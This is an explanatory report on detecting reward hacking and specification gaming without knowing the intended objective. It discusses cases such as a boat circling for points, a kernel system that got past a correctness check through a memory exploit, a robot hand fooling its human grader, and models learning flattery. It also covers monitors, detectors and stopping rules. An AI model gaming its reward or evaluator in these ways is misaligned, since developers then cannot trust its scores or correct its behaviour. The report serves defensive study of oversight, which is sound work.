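# Signals of specification gaming that do not require knowing the intended objective

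## Specification gaming and what a detector can use instead of the objective

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a task as written but misses what the people who wrote it wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in nearly those terms in *Specification gaming* (2020), and had by then collected around 60 examples. Much of the literature calls it "reward hacking", though some authors distinguish the two. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training, and studies "specification gaming" as behaviour that appears when the model is in use. This report uses "specification gaming" for both because a detector faces much the same problem in either case.

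The standard example is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the OpenAI team assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

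Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can tell that something has gone wrong, because they know what a race is. A program that reads only the score would rank the agent above the average human. This is easy to fix in CoastRunners by adding a check that the boat finishes. For a long code change or a piece of medical advice, there may be no such check, either because nobody can state the goal precisely enough or because it is too expensive to measure. A detector would then need some other signal.

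### Rewards, proxies and evaluators

Most of the systems discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for carrying a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. A language model is also a policy, since it maps a prompt to text.

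The intended objective, which many papers call the true reward, is what the designers want. They rarely have it in a form that a computer can evaluate millions of times, so they train on a stand-in, the proxy reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the boat's observed reward as equal to the true reward on most routes, but high in the lagoon, where the true reward is zero.

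For language models, the proxy comes from an evaluator. This may be a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which new responses people would prefer. It may also be a verifier, an automatic check that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, or another language model acting as judge. All of these discard information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument might get the same score.

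A small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) illustrates how much a model's score can differ from its performance on the objective. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, although only 2.2 percent were correct.

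Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A detector can examine this reasoning as well as the answer, even when the verifier scores only the answer.

Three pieces of measurement vocabulary come up constantly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

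Here P is the policy under study, Q is the policy it started from, and the sum runs over possible responses y. The divergence is the average, over responses the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a model used to open its answers with a compliment 1 percent of the time and now does so half the time, the divergence for that one choice is 0.5 × ln 50 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. It would be 1.6 whether the compliments were flattery that wrongly raises the reward model's score or a courtesy that users enjoy. Developers who train on a reward model usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy from moving too far from Q.

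Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use AUROC and F1 to evaluate detectors in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen gaming case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. F1 measures performance at a chosen alarm threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of gaming cases caught), or 2PR/(P+R). F1 depends on the mix of cases in the test. If two thirds of the policies in a test set are gaming, a detector that flags every policy has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8, even though it does not distinguish gaming policies from honest ones.

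### Which signals count

Here, a signal is a measurable quantity proposed as evidence of gaming. The signals of interest can be computed without the intended objective and without a list of known exploits. Such a list depends on knowledge of the objective, because someone had to decide that each entry was not what the designers wanted.

This rules out several methods that work well. Hidden tests, which a coding model cannot see while it writes its program, specify more of the objective than the visible tests do. A judge instructed to look for edited test files has already been told which exploit to look for. Classifiers trained on labelled exploits are also ruled out. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies how much supervision it takes to train a monitor for reward hacking in code, belongs in this group. A less obvious member is a monitor that *hacktrace* describes among related work, whose labels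 record only whether a hacking variant of a model or a control produced a given piece of work. Training it still requires a model that is known to hack, even though nobody has to identify the exploit.

TRACE, another method in the same survey of related work, cuts a model's reasoning short, forces an answer, and measures how much reward that answer earns. It qualifies as a detector that does not require knowing the intended objective, because the person running it does not have to know what the loophole is or whether there is one.

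Where people know the exploits, a detector that uses that knowledge may well outperform one that doesn't, so this distinction is not a ranking by quality. The difficulty is with exploits nobody has thought of yet. The boundary is also less clear than the two conditions suggest. Pan and colleagues give their detectors a trusted policy, which humans have verified to have acceptable but not maximal reward. That verification used the objective roughly, once and in advance, but the detector does not consult it again for each new policy.

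A signal can work without the objective even if testing it requires the objective. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, one author labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The detectors then compared each remaining policy with the trusted one without access to the true reward, which was used only to grade their answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lets its detectors use prompts, model outputs, task rubrics and the overall score, but not the information that determines when gaming really began. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gets its ground truth by planting loopholes that a program can monitor.

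Every accuracy figure for these signals comes from a setting where somebody knew the objective, or at least the loophole. The signals are most needed in settings where nobody knows either, and applying the figures there is an extrapolation.

### Substitutes for the objective

A detector that does not know the intended objective can still use other signals. The boat race shows how much each signal helps, starting with the easiest to use.

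Training already produces the proxy score, so using it as a signal requires no extra measurement. The boat scored 20 percent above human players on average, which is only slightly suspicious because agents that play a game properly also beat people, often by more. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that genuine and exploitative responses can both earn high proxy reward, so its detector uses the reward model's internal activations. Relying on the score alone means assuming that honest work does not reach such a level, or does not reach it so suddenly. TRACE also needs little beyond the proxy score, which it measures at several points along the reasoning, but it adds the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than doing the task.

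The next step up is a reference, meaning a policy or dataset that people believe to be mostly free of gaming. For the boat, recordings of human races would do. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations because the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. Next to those recordings, a boat circling in a lagoon stands out immediately. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes the reference in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it counts as hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In a driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. The definition still depends on the true reward, so it doesn't provide a way to measure whether a policy is hacking. A detector that has only the reference must assume that gaming moves a policy further from it, or in a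 different direction, than genuine improvement does.

A detector can also compare scores from several evaluators. If each has different weaknesses, an exploit that works on one should fail on the others, and their scores will diverge. In the boat example, a second scoring rule based on distance travelled along the track would have diverged from the target count within a lap. This method assumes that the evaluators do not all make the same mistake, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nobody can establish this from the scores alone.

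The most expensive option is to have a person inspect whatever the signal has flagged. The inspector uses some knowledge of the objective, but only after the fact and only on the flagged cases. This can work without specifying the objective in advance, because people can often recognise a failure that they could not have described beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues similarly observe that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it.

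Auditing a fraction of the accepted answers can work nearly as well as auditing all of them. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues also trained with a correction based on audits, each of which revealed whether an accepted answer was really correct. The model reached 97.2 percent correctness with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2 percent with audits of a quarter of them. However, those audits were always right, and human inspectors can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person grading it believed it had grasped the object.

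This list omits activations and gradients, the numbers inside a network as it runs and learns, because they cannot replace the objective on their own. An activation pattern is evidence of gaming only if someone can say what the pattern looks like when the model is not gaming, and that requires a reference or some other kind of assumption.

### Why behaviour and score cannot settle the matter

Behind all of these substitutes lies one argument:

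- **P1:** Whether a behaviour is gaming depends on what the designers intended, as well as on the behaviour and the reward they specified.
- **P2:** The same behaviour, with the same proxy score, can fit two different intentions, one that makes it a success and one that makes it gaming.
- **P3:** A quantity computed only from the behaviour and the proxy score takes the same value under both intentions.
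- **Conclusion:** No such quantity can settle whether the behaviour is gaming, unless someone adds an assumption about how gaming differs from honest work.

P1 follows from the definition, and the formal work on the subject is consistent with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats hackability as a relation between two reward functions, so the term does not apply to a single reward function on its own. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the first and second functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that switching from π to π′ raises expected reward under the first function and lowers it under the second.

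Their cleaning robot example illustrates P2. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a robot earns 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. One robot cleans only the attic and scores 1, while another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen and scores 0. If the owner cares about all three rooms equally, the robot with the higher score did the worse job, because it cleaned one room instead of two. If instead the owner has guests coming to sleep in the attic and doesn't care about the other rooms, the attic robot did exactly what the owner wanted, even though its movements and score are the same as in the first case.

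Moya and colleagues support P3 by proving that a hypothetical monitor may find no trace of gaming even in the complete training record, which includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. They compare a case in which every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both cases, so training runs the same way, and the two records have the same probability distribution. Any alarm rule is therefore equally likely to go off with or without gaming. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help the monitor much either. For every monitor and every accepted answer, there is a way of assigning correctness, consistent with the verifier, under which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time.

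Everitt and colleagues had proved a broader result of this kind in 2017. They showed that the worst-case regret of any agent (the true reward it loses compared with the best policy) is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Their proof starts with any world in which each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and some corruption turns it into the reward that the agent observes. It then constructs a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption first undoes the flip. The agent observes identical rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Their example is a robot that gets maximum reward for standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. It could decide that shower reward is suspect and bake cakes instead,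 but from its own data it cannot rule out that cake reward is the corrupt one.

Both theorems are open to the fair objection that they allow the designers to want anything at all. In the mirror world of the boat race, OpenAI would have wanted the boat to do whatever the true reward penalises, and nobody wants that. Real intentions are a small and fairly predictable set, and real exploits resemble one another, so we can't conclude that detection is impossible. But a detector needs information about what people tend to want and how exploits tend to look, which it can't get from scores alone, however many it has. Everitt and colleagues get their own positive results by adding assumptions, namely that some states are safe from corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. When a signal does well in an experiment, we should therefore ask whether its assumption would also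 hold elsewhere.

### A halted plane and a strange move in Go

Two cases put pressure on any such assumption, from opposite sides.

In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies for points. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded their agents for a "pacifist" run, which meant staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. The two rewards generally rose together. Larger networks steered better, fired less and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level. The simulation keeps running while the plane stays still, so these agents kept accumulating pacifist reward.

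Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into exploits of a flawed reward and exploits of a badly constrained environment, though the border between them is fuzzy. The boat is an example of the first kind and the plane mostly of the second. Whether the plane is gaming depends on what the person wanted. It is gaming for someone who wanted a high game score, because a plane that never moves passes no checkpoints. Someone who wanted only survival without violence would be satisfied, and a tester looking for bugs in the simulator would welcome the result. The log of pacifist reward would be the same in all three cases.

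The proxy score is little help, because a skilful pilot also earns a lot of it. A reference does better: next to any policy that actually flies, a motionless plane is conspicuous. Even that depends on what the detector compares. The plane's position gives the bug away at once. A comparison of button presses might not, depending on which presses trigger it, and the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested compare actions. (They tested them on traffic and epidemic simulations, so nobody knows how they would have done here.)

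AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, provided the opposite case when it played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, professional commentators thought the move was an error, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

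In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A detector that uses human play as its reference would score the move as extreme, because the negative natural logarithm of that probability is about 9.2, compared with 0.7 for a move that humans choose half the time. This would have been a false alarm. The detector would have raised another two games later, when Lee Sedol played a move with the same 1-in-10,000 chance and won. A detector that used several evaluators would also have raised a false alarm on move 37 if the commentators had been among them. A strong player asked to inspect the move that afternoon might easily have confirmed the alarm, and would have needed to see another hundred moves before withdrawing it.

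Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the other end they place a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but flipped the red block over because its reward was the height of that block's bottom face. They add that there is no objective way to distinguish between solutions along the spectrum. We can still easily rule out specification gaming for move 37 without examining the move, because the aim of Go and the reward were both to win under the rules, which left no gap to exploit. In Riverraid, the pacifist reward differed from the game score, so there was a gap. A detector that compares behaviour with a reference has no access to that difference, and would flag both move 37 and the stalled plane.

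## Unusually high reward scores

The easiest check for specification gaming is to flag rewards that are too high. If exploits earn more reward than any legitimate solution can, gaming appears as an outlier among scores on the same task, or as a jump in a run whose score had been climbing slowly.

The threshold for a suspiciously high score usually comes from past scores, which show only what people or models have achieved so far. A few tasks have a limit that can be calculated, such as the shortest time in which a chip can do a given amount of arithmetic. A score beyond such a limit is much stronger evidence of specification gaming than a score that beats the previous record.

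### Which rewards leave room for an outlier

The assumption is most plausible when the reward has no natural maximum. In a video game, an agent can keep collecting points from a loop like the boat's for as long as the episode lasts. A program can achieve an enormous speed-up by skipping the work. A reward model's output has no upper limit, so a large enough scoring error can put a bad response far above any good one. Even in these cases an outlier is not guaranteed, and the boat scored only 20 percent higher than human players.

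A pass/fail test cannot score an exploit higher than an honest solution, because it gives both a reward of 1. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built several such cases for *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the paper that introduced TRACE. In one, a verifier for maths problems accepted either the correct answer or any negative number, and some models learned to reason as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. For one comparison of detectors, the team kept only responses with a reward of 1, so a detector that ranked them by reward would have had an AUROC of exactly 50 percent.

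The average reward over many problems is still somewhat informative. Wang, Joshi and colleagues count a model as hacking only if it gets more reward with the loophole than a model trained on the same task gets without it, so anyone who has both models can see the gap. But developers rarely have the model trained without the loophole, and successful training can also raise a pass rate from 60 to 95 percent. Distance from the starting policy, measured by KL, didn't help in these experiments either, since it rose in much the same way for both models.

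### Speed-ups that were too good

Some of the clearest outliers come from GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip. A kernel is usually scored by how many times faster it runs than the same operation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In early 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to turn PyTorch code into kernels and improves them by evolutionary search. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

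Outside analysts tried to verify the speed-ups and failed. Sakana AI then said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to Halfacree, the company had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel tasks, lists a similar exploit among the common ones. In this exploit, the evaluation code reads a kernel's output from the same memory as the reference answer, so a kernel that computes nothing appears correct and very fast.

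People are likely to check a claim of a hundredfold speedup, but the number alone was not enough to reveal the exploit. Sakana AI had the same scores before the announcement and took them for success. Other people discovered the problem by running the kernels.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at the company later tested a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025). The average fell to 1.49 when they left out close to 90 flawed tasks, most of them excluded because a language model judged the reference code inefficient. More than half of the apparent speed-up came from flawed tasks, yet an average of 3.13 would probably not have alarmed anyone.

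Lange and colleagues publish two of the extreme kernels, and both are difficult cases for a detector. One ran 123.6 times faster than PyTorch on a task that includes a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list in this task had only one entry, so the result was always 1, and the kernel wrote 1.0 without calculating anything. The other ran 51 times faster at multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, so the product only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number, a shortcut the reference code did not use.

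Lange and colleagues call both kernels "cheating". That is fair if the aim was to measure skill at writing kernels, since the score of 51 mostly reflects a slow baseline. The score would be just as much of an outlier if someone only needed the product of those two matrices, but that person would be glad to have the faster program.

A calculated limit avoids some of this ambiguity. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip:

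- The standard method needs 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. At the chip's peak of about 990 trillion a second, they take about 0.138 milliseconds.
- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes about 0.029 milliseconds.

The larger figure is the minimum possible time, so a kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds is almost certainly not doing the work. Real kernels are slower because they never use the chip perfectly, and the lab suggests that even a time close to the limit is a reason to investigate. This check would miss an exploit that makes a slow kernel look fast but not implausibly so.

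Reviewers can also use scores to choose what to inspect first, which doesn't require a threshold. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana AI's archive for each of 59 problems and reviewed it for gaming. If that kernel failed, it reviewed the next fastest, and so on until one passed or none were left. A high score is a weak signal of gaming, but using it this way is sensible because the exploits that distort a leaderboard most are at its top. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab similarly recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, even after all the automated checks, because new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones.

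In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for reward hacking on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a separate replication on one of the tasks, reports that METR found unusually high rates of reward hacking in some models and that abnormally high scores were among the signs it used. Some of the gaming on these tasks therefore produced abnormally high scores, but searching for such scores does not reveal how much gaming produced ordinary ones.

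Held-out tasks can reveal reward hacking even when the score looks normal. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* followed thousands of attempts by agents to optimise kernels and algorithms, and compared an easy-to-compute score that the agents could see with results on realistic tasks that they could not. The study treats a rise in the visible score without a rise in the hidden results as reward hacking. But held-out tasks, like hidden tests, rely on knowledge of the intended objective.

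### Why a rising score does not show when quality falls

With a learned reward model, a policy can go wrong without any sudden jump in reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score every response, they could plot the quality that is normally hidden.

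Quality first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in quality, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy reward model and its training data. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at d = e, or about 2.7.

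Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If we assume for illustration that it equals d exactly, the two scores develop like this:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.00 | 0.62 |
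| 7.39 | 55 | 7.39 | 0.00 |

By the last row, the gold score has lost all of its improvement, while the proxy score is at its highest. The proxy score rises past the gold score's peak without any distinctive change. Someone who knew α and β could calculate where to stop, but estimating them requires gold scores, and the stopping point is sensitive to their values. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to about 4.5.

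*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not do.

Whether quality eventually falls or only levels off depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that choosing responses with higher proxy scores then always raises expected quality, but by less than the proxy score rises. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the proxy score. The decline they observed must therefore have another cause, and they attribute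 it mostly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined the more extreme case of heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. They proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no real gain in quality.

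Suppose that under the starting policy, the probability of a response scoring above x is 1/x², so one response in a trillion scores above a million. A new policy answers as before 999 times out of 1,000, and the rest of the time picks a response that scores above a million. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is tiny, at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.028, but its average score rises by at least about 1,000. If the enormous scores are pure error, average quality barely changes.

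A penalty on KL divergence would hardly restrain this policy. An alarm on individual scores would easily catch a score of a million, but only if the sample included one of the rare responses. A sample of 100 responses would include none of them about nine times out of ten. So heavy-tailed errors are dangerous for training but, given enough samples, easy to detect with this signal. Errors with thinner tails produce the gradual decline in the table, where there may be no outlier to find.

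More recent work suggests a limit that does not come from past scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy can never exceed

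σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Setting p = 1 gives the highest limit, and the real gain is then at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. At least part of any larger proxy gain is not real. The heavy-tailed policy above has a proxy gain far over its limit, which is 0.24 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.028.

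In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable quality grew with the data roughly as the theory predicts. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. They also leave other distributions of quality to future work. Using the limit as an alarm would require estimating σ, which means measuring true quality on at least a sample.

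### Records that are real

A real improvement can trigger a false alarm, as happens with matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes a number of operations proportional to n³. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. A detector that compared this exponent with the standard method's would have flagged a sudden drop of 0.19.

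Checking the result against a calculated limit would not have flagged it as suspicious. Any method has to write down all n² entries of the product, so the exponent cannot be below 2, and 2.81 is well above that.

The 0.138-millisecond limit counts the operations of the standard method, and Strassen's method needs fewer. For n = 4096, n^2.81 is about 14 billion, roughly a tenth of the standard count, ignoring constant factors. Those factors reduce the saving considerably, but a legitimate kernel could in principle beat the 0.138-millisecond limit. It could not beat the 0.029 milliseconds for moving the data, because every method has to read both matrices and write the result.

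A chat response with a record score from a reward model can't be verified by calculation, as Strassen's matrix multiplication method can, by multiplying out his formulas. Someone has to read the response, and may be as unsure whether it is good as the commentators were about AlphaGo's move 37.

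## Sudden changes in behaviour

An abrupt change in a policy's behaviour is another possible sign of gaming, and it can appear even when the score looks ordinary. If a chatbot starts ending most of its answers by praising its own work, anyone who reads the training logs will notice, even if the reward has barely changed. Treating such a change as evidence of gaming means assuming that honest skill builds up gradually while exploits take over quickly.

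Researchers often use "phase transition", a term from physics, for two kinds of abrupt change. One is a difference between models, as when networks above a certain size behave differently from smaller ones. The other is a change over time within a single training run. An abrupt difference between models is little evidence of an abrupt change during training, because the large networks may have developed their strategy gradually over thousands of steps. Only a change within a run can trigger an alarm while that run is still going.

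### A car that stopped merging

In 2022, Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes trained on flawed proxy rewards. They wrote nine proxies for Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. For four of those five, the drop was sharp and came with a change of strategy.

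In the clearest case, simulated cars have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the self-driving ones. The aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake. The average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

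Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and every car then drives at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp car stays put and the other 19 drive at 22, the average is 20.9. The second outcome earns more proxy reward, even though the driver on the ramp never arrives.

At the model size where the strategy changed, proxy reward rose quickly while true reward fell. Like the circling boat, the parked car is obvious to anyone watching but can't be seen in the score. A program could detect it only by tracking something like the share of time each car stands still, and someone would have to think of that measurement first.

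The transition in the epidemic simulation is harder to judge. The proxy counted health and economic costs but left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks tightened social distancing earlier, when hospitals showed little sign of an outbreak, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because restrictions without a visible cause might provoke unrest. An epidemiologist might call the early tightening good policy, and the change in behaviour would be just as sudden either way.

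The insulin networks were trained on a proxy that measured health risk but ignored the cost of treatment, and their true reward fell with size without a sharp break. In one of the Riverraid tasks, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, true reward did not fall in larger networks. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that kind of proxy for longer, its true reward rose and then declined, so a study of network size alone would have missed the problem. The sharp transitions came with little warning, so the team proposed its detectors based on a trusted policy.

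### Why training can turn against the objective

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such reversals geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners represent policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Training moves the point in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises true reward as long as the directions that raise the two rewards fastest are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a face, training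 can only move it along that face, which may lower true reward.

For example, a chatbot might check its facts in a share x of its answers to one kind of question and flatter the user in a share y of its answers to another kind. The reachable points form a square, with x and y each between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y, the true reward is 2x − y, and training starts at x = y = 0.5.

- Training first raises x twice as fast as y, until the policy reaches x = 1 and y = 0.75. The proxy rises from 1.5 to 2.75 and the true reward from 0.5 to 1.25.
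- After that, only y can still rise. By the time it reaches 1, the proxy has risen to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

Flattery grows from the start, so its presence doesn't mark the turning point. The true reward reverses abruptly there, but the developer can't see it. The proxy reward does provide a clue, because it rises by about 2.24 units per unit of movement before the turning point and by only 1 afterwards.

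Karwowski and colleagues use this clue in a stopping rule. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the example, θ is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 80 percent of the maximum. The gain falls to 45 percent at the turn, so training would stop there, just in time.

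The team tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. Choosing a value for θ, which the rule needs, also requires knowing roughly how good the proxy is.

The same geometry explains how a small difference can change a whole strategy. If the chatbot's proxy is 2x + 0.01y, the fully trained chatbot flatters in every answer of the second kind, but if the proxy is 2x − 0.01y, it flatters in none of them, because the best policy has moved to another corner of the square. A larger network might also reach a corner that a smaller one cannot, although Karwowski and colleagues did not vary network size.

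### Slow beginnings and fast takeovers

The geometry describes the path of training but not its speed. A simple model of natural selection helps with that. Let p be the share of answers that use an exploit, and suppose that the exploit always earns more reward than the alternatives by the same margin. Its share then grows as

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

where s measures the strength of that advantage. The factor p is there because training can only reinforce exploits that the model tries, and the factor 1 − p because the exploit can only replace answers that don't already use it. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at the constant rate s, so the time from p₁ to p₂ is

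t = (1/s) · [ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))]

If an exploit has a constant advantage s per training step, its share of answers takes about 9.2/s steps to grow from 0.01 percent to 50 percent, but only 4.4/s steps to grow from 10 percent to 90 percent. With s at 0.05, the exploit needs 184 steps to reach half of all answers and stays below 1 percent for the first 92. Growing from 10 to 90 percent takes 88 steps. Even when the exploit appears in 1 percent of answers, a developer who reads 100 of them has a 37 percent chance of missing it entirely. The takeover therefore looks sudden even though the exploit's advantage hasn't changed.

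This is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models to track traits that spread during training even though the reward does not target them.

Some evidence suggests that language models learn in roughly this way. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while training changes how often a model uses each one. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the main component of the change in a model's parameters grows roughly linearly. Such steady growth can still produce sudden changes in behaviour, just as log-odds that rise linearly produce an S-shaped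 curve in p.

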